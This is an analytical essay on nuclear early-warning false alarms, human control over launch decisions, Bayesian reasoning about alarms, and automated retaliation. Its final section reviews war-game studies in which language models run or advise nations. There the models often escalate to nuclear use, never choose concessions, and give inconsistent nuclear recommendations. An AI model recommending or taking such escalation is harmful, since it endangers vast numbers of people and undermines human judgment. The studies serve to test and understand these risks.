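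Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at three in the morning about some 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. According to Gates, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back and was a minute away from phoning Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the incident to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980. June seems more likely because of the hour and the computer chip that produced erroneous twos, but Gates blames an exercise tape, which points to 1979. This often-repeated account is second-hand and its date is uncertain, so it is weak evidence for what happened minute by minute.

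A less famous alarm may be closer to what people fear from AI. On October 3, 1979, a West Coast radar reported a submarine-launched missile due to land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo to Brzezinski, Odom (1979) describes listening to NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer considered a higher-level call that would have brought in Brzezinski and Brown, but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. The radar had detected a real object, part of an old rocket falling out of orbit, which was misinterpreted as a missile.

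### Petrov's alarm and the Norwegian rocket

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker south of Moscow that had to validate such warnings. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the likely cause. The satellite viewed the missile fields in Montana at a very shallow angle, with the sun in line behind them. High clouds probably reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors, where it resembled the hot gas from a rocket.

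Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found no fault. The satellite's visual picture did not confirm a launch, and he reported the alarm as false. He later said that he did not expect a surprise attack, even in a tense year, and thought that nobody would start a war with five missiles. Another reason was that the system had entered service only nine months earlier and had a record of false alarms. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also considered that ground radars showed nothing. Those radars could give Soviet leaders at most 15 minutes of warning, and the satellites were meant to extend that to about 30.

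In 2000, Forden and colleagues called the incident "all but disastrous" and Petrov a hero. Pavel Podvig, one of those colleagues, has since become more skeptical, and argues in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that people have somewhat exaggerated the danger. The alarm seems to have gone up the chain automatically, whatever Petrov thought of it, and such alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. Podvig found no evidence that anyone there considered acting on this one. If they had, the most they could have obtained from the political leadership was a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order but does not order a launch. Soviet procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

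If Podvig is right, the Soviet decision not to rely on launch on warning protected the world at least as much as Petrov did. His account of the procedures comes mainly from interviews, memoirs and semi-official histories, because almost no documents on Soviet accidents are public. It also describes only the rules, and nobody knows whether frightened leaders would have followed them.

On January 25, 1995, a Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected a research rocket that scientists had launched from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. The rocket was much larger than anything previously launched from the site, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. The radar had worked correctly. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators because people failed to pass it on.

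The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal through which Russian leaders can authorize nuclear use, to talk to his commanders. Podvig doubts this, and no disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals. Some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin a day after the launch. There is also no reliable account of how long anyone spent deciding or who called off the alarm. The case shows that a warning system can mistake a peaceful launch for a threat, but it is weak evidence that a president came within minutes of launching nuclear weapons.

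### Where the person sat in Perimeter

Perimeter was the Soviet system for retaliating if the leaders were dead. In a crisis, the leaders would issue the preliminary command, which allowed a reserve command post to send a launch order if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and established that it had lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff.

IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describes the device's logic as a series of if-then rules. If the lines to the General Staff still worked and there were no further signs of attack for 15 minutes to an hour, the system shut itself down. If the lines were dead, authority passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, possibly a junior officer. If that person chose to fire, special rockets would launch and radio the launch order directly to missiles in their silos.

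Blair (1993), drawing on interviews with people who had designed and operated the system, called it a doomsday machine. Many later accounts leave out the officers in the bunker entirely. Planners discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s. Podvig, citing Soviet papers discussed in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), writes that this mode lacked support among the leaders and that the system never operated that way. It is unknown how much freedom the officers had.

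Perimeter had a human in the loop by the definition used for weapons, but it is hard to say that it had meaningful human control. The officer would have had no superior to consult and little information beyond the system's own finding that the country's leaders were dead. However, a reliable means of retaliation may have made it easier for those leaders to wait out a false alarm, since they could delay a launch without losing the ability to retaliate.

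### Patriot and Vincennes

In some cases involving conventional weapons, the last safeguard failed. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile, apparently heading for the battery. The criteria for that classification were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The jet's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications equipment to get a wider picture of the air traffic.

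The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. They had about a minute to decide, and they approved the shot, so having a human in the loop did not prevent it.

On April 2, another Patriot unit killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misidentified the plane as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre describes how an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready without intending to fire. The launchers were in automatic mode, so they fired once they were ready. The officer could still have prevented the attack if he had known what his order would do. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

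On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard, although the ship's computer had correct data on the plane. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the flight took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded an aircraft that was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members reported that it was descending toward them and transmitting a military code, and they took it for an F-14 fighter. After hearing of the possible threat, the captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire.

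Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated for the Navy, compared the crew's statements with the ship's tapes. He concluded that stress and an early report of an F-14 had led them to fit the data to what they expected. The crew probably picked up the military code from another aircraft on the ground, because an operator had left the identification equipment pointed at the airport.

The human error in the Vincennes case includes that of the people who designed the displays. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out from changing numbers on a small display. Later analysts also found that the system had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a distant Navy plane that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have got accurate data, but for the Navy plane.

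### "A human saved us, so keep a human"

The cases support this inference less strongly than its popularity suggests. In 1979 and 1980, officers rejected the warnings mainly because independent sensors disagreed with them. Software can make that comparison too. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that after the June alarms, NORAD added programs that checked whether each outgoing message matched its source data. If Gates is right about Brzezinski, the person closest to the president was ready to retaliate, and a report from the other sensors changed his mind.

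Petrov asked whether an attack made sense, which is harder to automate. His rule that nobody starts a war with five missiles worked in his case, but it would not have helped in November 1979, when the screens showed 1,400. It would also have misled him if someone had tried to kill the Soviet leadership with a handful of missiles.

Nobody knows what would have happened with someone else on duty, though Podvig thinks others would probably have recognized the 1983 alarm as false. Evidence from many crews at once is rare, but in the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 Soviet missile command centers an order to go on combat alert, and all but one recognized it as a mistake. That is encouraging if several centers have to fail before a disaster, but much less so if one is enough. Their errors may not be independent either. On the Vincennes, a mistaken early report shaped what several people thought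 they saw.

In criticisms summarized by the National Security Archive, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that commanders might have launched bombers if one of these alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. Nobody can test this, but it is plausible because the crews relied partly on their sense that an attack was unlikely that day.

There are too few cases to say how reliable people are. A clean record is consistent with a wide range of risks, as are the decades without an accidental nuclear war. If ten serious alarms had each carried a 26% chance of a launch, the world would still have had about a 5% chance of getting through all ten (0.74 to the power of ten). There were thousands of smaller scares, including 3,703 routine conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, but crews dismissed most of them so early that they provide little evidence of how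 people decide under pressure.

Selection effects also distort these case histories. If an officer had believed a false alarm and started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to record it, so the surviving nuclear cases include only people who judged correctly or whose mistakes did not matter. Records of conventional accidents are skewed the other way, because boards of inquiry investigate airliners that crews shot down but rarely the many that crews correctly left alone. Comparing cases like Petrov's with cases like the Vincennes therefore cannot show how often people judge correctly.

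Secrecy makes the sample worse. Brown promised Carter in June 1980 that the Pentagon would be "brutally honest internally" but would make its repairs "with a minimum of publicity". The public learned of the May 28 alarm only decades later. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, records another emergency conference, which lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer mistake. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) announced more records of false alarms from 1977 to 1980. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that Sagan's standard study of nuclear accidents lacked many of these documents. The well-known nuclear cases also come from only two countries.

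None of these systems used modern AI. They ran on fixed rules, and their errors were often crude. In June 1980, crews had clues that the alarm was false because their screens contradicted each other and showed random twos and missiles that had supposedly already landed. AI software that merged the sensor data into one consistent picture could hide such clues while leaving the error in place. AI could also have prevented some of these alarms, for example by learning to recognize sunlight reflected off clouds.

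Better machines might also make people less careful. Podvig thinks that Soviet operators dismissed false alarms partly because they knew their equipment was unreliable. Operators will have more trust in a system that has been right for ten years than Soviet officers had in Petrov's satellites, and they may be less likely to question its first serious mistake. The case histories include no warning system that reliable, so experiments on automation bias would have to test whether people do become less careful.

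## How automation changes error rates and incentives, in theory

Serious nuclear alarms have been too rare to yield error rates, so much of the debate rests on simple models of false alarms, decision time, threats and the survival of nuclear forces. The numbers in the worked examples below illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of real risks.

### What a single alarm means

A warning system can miss an attack, or it can report one that is not happening. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much an alarm should raise the estimated chance of an attack:

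chance of attack given an alarm = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the prior chance of an attack, before any alarm, d is the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f is the chance that it raises an alarm when there is no attack.

Suppose the prior probability of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and the system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one in every 1,000 days without an attack. Over 100 million days, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm was real would therefore be only about 1%.

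Software that cut false alarms tenfold would raise that 1% to about 9%. Adding a second independent sensor with the original error rates instead would raise it to about 91%, because both sensors would raise a false alarm together on only one quiet day in a million.

| Evidence | Chance of attack |
|---|---|
| One alarm | About 1% |
| One alarm, from a system with a tenth of the false alarms | About 9% |
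| Alarms from two independent sensors | About 91% |
| Two alarms, if 1 in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms also fools the second | About 50% |
| Two alarms, if 1 in 10 of them also fools the second | About 9% |
| One alarm, while an independent second sensor shows nothing | About 0.01% |

The last row is close to what happened in November 1979, when working radars showed none of the missiles on the American screens.

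People easily confuse a sensor's accuracy with the chance of an attack. On October 5, 1960, an American radar system raised a false alarm at a level that supposedly meant a 99.9% likelihood of attack, according to an account in *Man and Machine* (2013). In the example, the system stays silent on 99.9% of days without an attack, yet an alarm means only about a 1% chance of attack.

Fetter and Sankaran (2024) explain in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that US doctrine allows the president to launch land-based missiles on warning only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack, a rule called dual phenomenology. They add that nobody outside Russia knows whether Russia has the same rule.

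The 91% figure holds only if the two sensors make mistakes for different reasons. Sunlight on clouds can fool an infrared satellite but not a radar. A single AI model that merges data from both can undo this independence in at least two ways. A flaw in its training or code can distort its reading of both sensors. The model may also learn to give a faint radar echo more weight when a satellite has just reported a launch. This is often sensible, but the model's reading of the radar then depends partly on the satellite's report, and an officer who sees only the combined result cannot tell that it does.

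An ideal model would lose nothing by merging the data, because it would do the Bayesian calculation itself and allow for shared errors. To build one, engineers would need to know how often the sensors fail together, and such failures are too rare to give much data. The model's confidence score may not help either. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program for recognizing missiles that was right 25% of the time after engineers changed the viewing angle, while its estimated success rate was 90%.

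Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, acknowledge that merging sensor data reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, speeds up detection and keeps the system working if a sensor fails. To keep the benefits of both merged and separate assessment, they suggest having separate software assess the data from each type of sensor and using the merged result only as advice. They think China probably lacks a strict two-sensor rule, but they infer this mainly from published research on merging sensor data and say that nobody can be highly confident.

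The case for AI in warning is that it could reduce both kinds of error, since it can compare a signal with many past launches and does not get tired. An essay in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical algorithm that gives leaders strong evidence that an alert is false. In Bayesian terms, such evidence would work like the silent second sensor in the table. In his essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Long suggests that AI could also help prevent human errors elsewhere in nuclear command, such as the Air Force's mishandling of nuclear weapons in 2007, and could keep codes and software up to date. Other proposed uses include searching a state's own command systems for weaknesses that hackers could exploit.

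However, armed forces can use better software in different ways. Every warning system has a threshold, and lowering it catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) adds that the right moment to warn also depends on how long a response takes to prepare. A state with a more accurate system could keep its threshold and have fewer false alarms, or lower it to catch stealthier missiles and have as many false alarms as before. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the main concern was missed attacks. If China's military shares that concern, it might choose the lower threshold.

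The result also depends heavily on the prior, which nobody knows. If a crisis made an attack 100 times more likely, a single alarm would imply about a 50% chance of attack instead of 1%. If the prior were 1 in 10 million, even two independent alarms would imply only about a 9% chance. Software can also distort the prior. The Soviet program VRYAN assessed the risk of an American first strike, but *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed.

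Relying on a low prior probability of attack is also risky, because an enemy could exploit it. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes how an attacker might persuade American warning crews that a nuclear explosion at high altitude was a meteorite, or wear them down beforehand with false alarms.

Engineers can learn more about a sensor's false-alarm rate by testing it, but the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) points out that the timing of the next false alarm will remain random. They cannot test the prior probability of an attack in the same way, because there has never been a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* calls probabilities based on so little evidence "fuzzy". Analysts can therefore use Bayes' rule to judge whether a change in the warning system helps, but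 not to calculate the actual chance that a particular alarm is real.

### Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time

Leaders could use the minutes that software saves either to check a warning or to act on it sooner, but Fetter and Sankaran's figures suggest that there are few to gain in the fastest case. To be sure of launching all its land-based missiles before they are destroyed, the United States needs a presidential order at least nine minutes before the first warhead lands. After radar has confirmed an attack by ordinary long-range missiles, the president has about 14 minutes to give that order. Warning crews take three minutes to assess an attack, so software that did their work instantly would add at most three minutes to the president's time.

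New weapons could shorten the time for a decision much more. A hypersonic glide vehicle flies lower than an ordinary warhead, so radar detects it later. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that an attack with such vehicles would cut the decision time by 12 minutes, leaving about two. They point out that Russia or China would need hundreds of these vehicles to threaten most of the 400 American missile silos. The United States could then respond by accepting two different infrared signals, one from the launch and one from the glide, in place of radar confirmation. That would save time but make the two sources of warning less independent.

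The argument that AI will leave states less time to make decisions depends on how rivals react to each other. Suppose one state's software can prepare a strike in two minutes instead of ten. Its rival cannot know whether the first state will use the other eight minutes to think, so it assumes the state won't and shortens its own procedures. The first state sees this and does the same. Both end up with less time than they wanted, although neither intended to attack.

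Automated systems can also react to each other before people understand what is happening. Schwartz and Horowitz give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but the damage from a nuclear exchange could not be reversed.

Some conflicts leave leaders almost no time to decide. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to speed up its response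 with AI. But no software could make 45 seconds long enough for a leader to deliberate, so the realistic choices are to let a machine decide or to wait and see what the missile does. In this case, Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

The compression argument assumes that acting first brings an advantage and that leaders will use the time they save to act sooner. A state whose forces would survive an attack gains little from hurrying. Rules can also prevent an earlier launch. If a state forbids launch on warning until radar confirms the attack, faster analysis of satellite data cannot bring the launch forward, and leaders can use the extra minutes only for checking and consultation.

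Using AI to make communications more resilient might give leaders more time to decide than using it to speed up analysis. If AI could reliably reroute orders after an attack, leaders would have less reason to launch before their command system was destroyed. Fetter and Sankaran see a similar benefit in replacing a few large military satellites with thousands of small ones, which would be much harder for an enemy to disable.

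*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concedes that delegating decisions to AI could make them more rational. A frightened leader with ten minutes to decide is likely to decide poorly. Still, Shanahan judges that the risks of greatly shortening nuclear timelines, or of reducing human involvement in a launch, probably outweigh the benefits. A panelist at the February 2026 roundtable of nuclear and AI experts argued that delay is useful because it gives diplomats time to talk. The theory does not determine whether leaders would use the minutes they gain to deliberate or give them up by acting sooner, since that depends on their plans, their fears and what they believe the other side will do.

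### Why an automatic threat can be more credible

A nuclear threat against another nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a leader who would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still take steps that raise the risk of one, and the rival may back down to escape that risk. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

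Schwartz and Horowitz use Thomas Schelling's example of two mountain climbers tied together to explain how raising the risk of an accident can put pressure on an opponent. If one climber threatens to jump, the other will not believe it, because both would die. But if the first climber moves closer to the edge, a fatal slip becomes more likely, and the other may give in.

In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated launch system could work the same way. Leaders can also raise the risk by putting missiles on high alert or giving officers the authority to launch, but a person still makes the final choice and may refuse. The threat of retaliation would not deter a computer unless its programmers wrote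 the consequences into its instructions.

A threat can deter even if it is unlikely to be carried out. Suppose a state would gain 10 units by crossing a rival's red line and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear strike. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of a strike is greater than 1%. If it believes a human leader would almost surely reconsider, and puts the chance at 0.1%, it should cross the line. If it thinks an automated system has even a 5% chance of firing, it should hold back.

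An automated threat is more credible if nobody can call off the launch, but then nobody can stop a launch triggered by mistake either. Every safeguard against an accident, such as an override or a requirement for human approval, gives the rival a reason to doubt the threat. A government that wants to coerce others therefore has an incentive to resist safeguards or to hide the ones it has. Even a small risk of error adds up over time. An automated system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing by mistake each year would have about a 3% chance of doing so within 30 years. If two rivals each had such a system, the chance that at least one would fire by mistake over the same period would be about 6%.

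Automation also makes bluffing more dangerous. A government could announce an automated system and secretly leave it switched off. If rivals came to expect such bluffs, one of them might cross a red line when the system was switched on, starting a war that neither side had chosen. Schelling's logic also requires the rival to know about the commitment. In a game of chicken, a driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver doesn't see it, and both drivers crash if they do it at the same time.

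Commitment matters less for simple deterrence, because most leaders already believe that a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state would probably provoke nuclear retaliation. An automatic threat would help most when a state had another goal, such as keeping others from helping a country it had invaded. Even for such goals, scholars disagree about whether nuclear threats work. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defense. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that automated launch might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

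In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin wrote that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, because new weapons could destroy its command system before anyone could order retaliation. If retaliation were certain, a surprise attack would be pointless. As with Perimeter, leaders might also feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. But the system would relieve that pressure only if it waited for nuclear explosions and proof that the leaders were dead. A machine that fired on warning would remove the time for checking that the system is supposed to provide. Nearly all scholars who are relatively optimistic about AI still see substantial risk in removing people from the decision.

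In the model, a government is either committed or not, but real commitment is less clear-cut because people have to design the machine, switch it on and perhaps decide not to override it. A rival may therefore still expect them to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiments with British legislators and members of the public can show how people react to a described threat, but not how a government would act in a crisis. The theory also provides no way to estimate how often such a machine would fail.

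### How AI could threaten second-strike forces

Silos and air bases are easy to find, so second-strike forces depend heavily on weapons that move and hide, such as submarines and truck-mounted missiles. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warns that new sensors and large-scale data analysis may expose both, leaving states unable to guarantee nuclear retaliation after a first strike.

Better tracking of a rival's weapons could raise the risk of war even if AI played no part in launch decisions. Suppose a leader fears an attack and counts losses on a scale from 0, for peace, to 100, for being struck first. If striking first would bring heavy retaliation and a loss of 80, it would make sense only if the leader were more than 80% sure that an attack was coming. If AI helped find most of the rival's weapons and cut that loss to 30, the threshold would fall to 30%. A false alarm that left the leader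 40% sure could then start a war, which it would not have done before. Real leaders may not weigh millions of deaths this way, but the example shows how better tracking can make the same warning more dangerous.

To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to find, identify and track its weapons, then destroy nearly all of them at once. Suppose the rival has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five would survive, and the chance of destroying all of them would be only 0.6%. Even at 99% per weapon, the attacker would have just a 37% chance of escaping retaliation entirely. A country that relies on one submarine at sea is more vulnerable, because its rival has to find only one target.

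Fetter and Sankaran explain why each step is difficult. Satellites with ordinary cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they have about 30% of the time over land. In 2021, four important American submarine and bomber bases were all visible at once for less than 1% of the year. Radar works at night and through clouds, but in 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost $66 billion to $95 billion to design, build and operate for 20 years. Those satellites could have taken detailed images of a given area only 20% to 40% of the time. Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each. Each covers about a hundredth of the area a large one would have, but hundreds or thousands together could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

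An attacker would need AI to search so many images, but Bayes' rule is a problem for the attacker too. Suppose 100 missile launchers are hidden among 100,000 similar trucks. Software that recognized 99% of launchers and mistook only 1% of trucks for launchers would flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 trucks. A defender can also deliberately make the search harder. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that looked like an ordinary truck, and AI can now produce large numbers of decoy radio signals.

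A mobile launcher can move during the 20 to 40 minutes a long-range missile takes to arrive. The United States has avoided equipping its nuclear missiles to receive new target data in flight, partly for fear that an enemy could interfere. An attacker would therefore have to destroy everywhere the launcher could have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen warheads for each launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen for each one that could use other roads or drive off-road.

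Submarines are even harder to find from space. A submarine moving at 5 knots and 100 meters down makes no detectable waves on the surface. Mishra, in *Could unmanned underwater vehicles undermine nuclear deterrence?*, sees a different danger in unmanned vehicles that search underwater. Many small ones could wait in a strait or near a naval base, listen for a submarine and follow it. With no operator nearby, AI could help them distinguish its sound from those of waves, whales and merchant ships. They would still have to report what they find, which is difficult because radio signals barely penetrate seawater, and small batteries limit how fast and how far they can follow.

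Unmanned aircraft could hunt for mobile launchers on land, but air defenses could shoot them down, and they cannot fly freely over a rival's territory in peacetime. Unmanned weapons could also carry out some of the attacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons could attack command systems and nuclear weapons especially quickly. The Arms Control Association cites India's strike of May 2025 as an example of an attack on nuclear-related infrastructure. India's missiles had AI guidance, which does not show that they chose their own targets. Even if they had, a rule that covered only AI in nuclear command would not have applied to them.

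A state that doubts its forces would survive a first strike can build more weapons, hide them better or adopt launch on warning. Launch on warning brings back the false-alarm problem, because the state has to act on ambiguous signs. Su and colleagues describe a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that proposed mobile land-based missiles in case AI and new sensors made US submarines easier to find. Mobile missiles could protect the second-strike force without requiring faster launch decisions, though a rival might see them as a buildup.

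AI may also help the side that is trying to hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* includes researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" by making deception more effective. Fetter and Sankaran think a capable state should be able to counter constant surveillance, but are unsure whether governments would trust their countermeasures enough to avoid building more weapons.

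Much of this reassurance depends on what surveillance and new missiles cost today. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could make the necessary satellites, guidance and missile defenses much cheaper. An attacker whose defenses could shoot down a few surviving missiles would not need to find every weapon. The argument depends on very large industrial gains and on a rival failing to respond while the attacker builds and launches the satellites. A large and lasting lead in AI would make both more plausible.

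*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* finds that the United States had important successes in tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War, and that second-strike forces were far more vulnerable than most analysts believed. These successes make it easier to imagine AI improving tracking further. The same history shows that vulnerability does not automatically lead to a first strike, perhaps because nobody could be sure of finding every weapon.

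No one can tell from these models how vulnerable a particular country's forces are now. A government that can track a rival's submarines has good reason to keep that ability secret, because the rival would change their routes or equipment if it knew. The rival has to plan based on what it suspects, so fear of AI tracking could push it toward launch on warning even if the tracking does not work.

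## Experiments with language models and with people

Theory does not settle how often software would recommend escalation in a nuclear crisis, or how people would react to its advice or to an automated threat. Researchers study these questions with simulated crises. In some studies, language models govern imaginary countries or advise real ones. In others, cadets, members of parliament or ordinary citizens respond to invented scenarios.

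### Language models in charge of a country

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations in a war game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

The same year, Lamparth and colleagues tested models and national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis with no nuclear options. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues write only that the models can be. Both report that changes to the scenario shifted the models' choices. The comparison with experts is valuable because neither of the larger 2026 studies has one.

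In Payne's own experiment, three newer models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program imitated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

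Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself. Payne's percentages work out to these counts:

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

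In 95% of games, both sides at least made nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations, which do not involve using a weapon. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) misreads this result when it reports that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The models reached the level of tactical use, meaning the use of smaller nuclear weapons on the battlefield, in 32 of 42 appearances, or about 76%. This figure may still overstate deliberate use, because it counts every action at or above that level, including threats of a larger strike and possibly accidents.

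Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when the accident rule escalated its choices of a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign. Some of Payne's footnotes nevertheless describe these two outcomes as the model's choice.

No model picked any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made opponents de-escalate. Opponents did so after 25% of nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those at the tactical level or above.

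Payne also concludes that conflict sped up when both sides found each other credible. The evidence for this is thin, because each model played itself only once and the differences between games could easily be chance. When Claude played itself, both sides had high credibility, and the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Both sides also had high credibility when GPT-5.2 played itself, but that game lasted all 40 turns. When Gemini played itself, both sides had low credibility, and the game reached nuclear use on the first turn.

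### Language models as advisers

Jensen and colleagues, from a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend what a state should do. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country in the leading role and added sentences that raised the pressure, which gave 9,514 prompts. They gave each model every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

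In the escalation scenarios, the model had to pick one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Together, the two nuclear options made up between 8% of answers (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM), both from Chinese models. Random choice would have produced 40%, since two of the five options were nuclear.

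A model that escalates little on average can still occasionally make dangerous recommendations. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9%. A model's behavior in one area also did not reliably predict its behavior in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate with arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

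The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers to an escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and the Chinese model DeepSeek did so for 42%. An official who asked only once would see one confident answer and not know that another run might have recommended something else.

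The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness in each answer. Less randomness would make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily safer. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in escalation scenarios, but recommended nuclear use most often.

### Deadlines, scoring, menus and wording

GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. In Payne's games, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64% of its appearances, while in Jensen and colleagues' tests, it recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts games and the second counts answers, and a game gives a model many chances to escalate. But if GPT-5.2 had a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, it would do so at least once in only about 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98^16). The rest of the gap has to come from differences in how the researchers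 set up the tests, or from how Payne counted.

Deadlines seem to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six appearances in games without an explicit deadline, and in all eight of its appearances in games with one. Against other models, it lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, a safety test without time pressure could be very misleading about how a model would behave in a crisis.

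The scoring probably made the deadlines more dangerous. Every game had a winner, so a side that was behind on the last turn had little to lose within the game by gambling on a nuclear strike. For a real government, losing a disputed territory is far better than losing its cities. The scoring could also help explain why no model made a concession, although Payne suggests the cause may be the models' training or an excessive concern for reputation.

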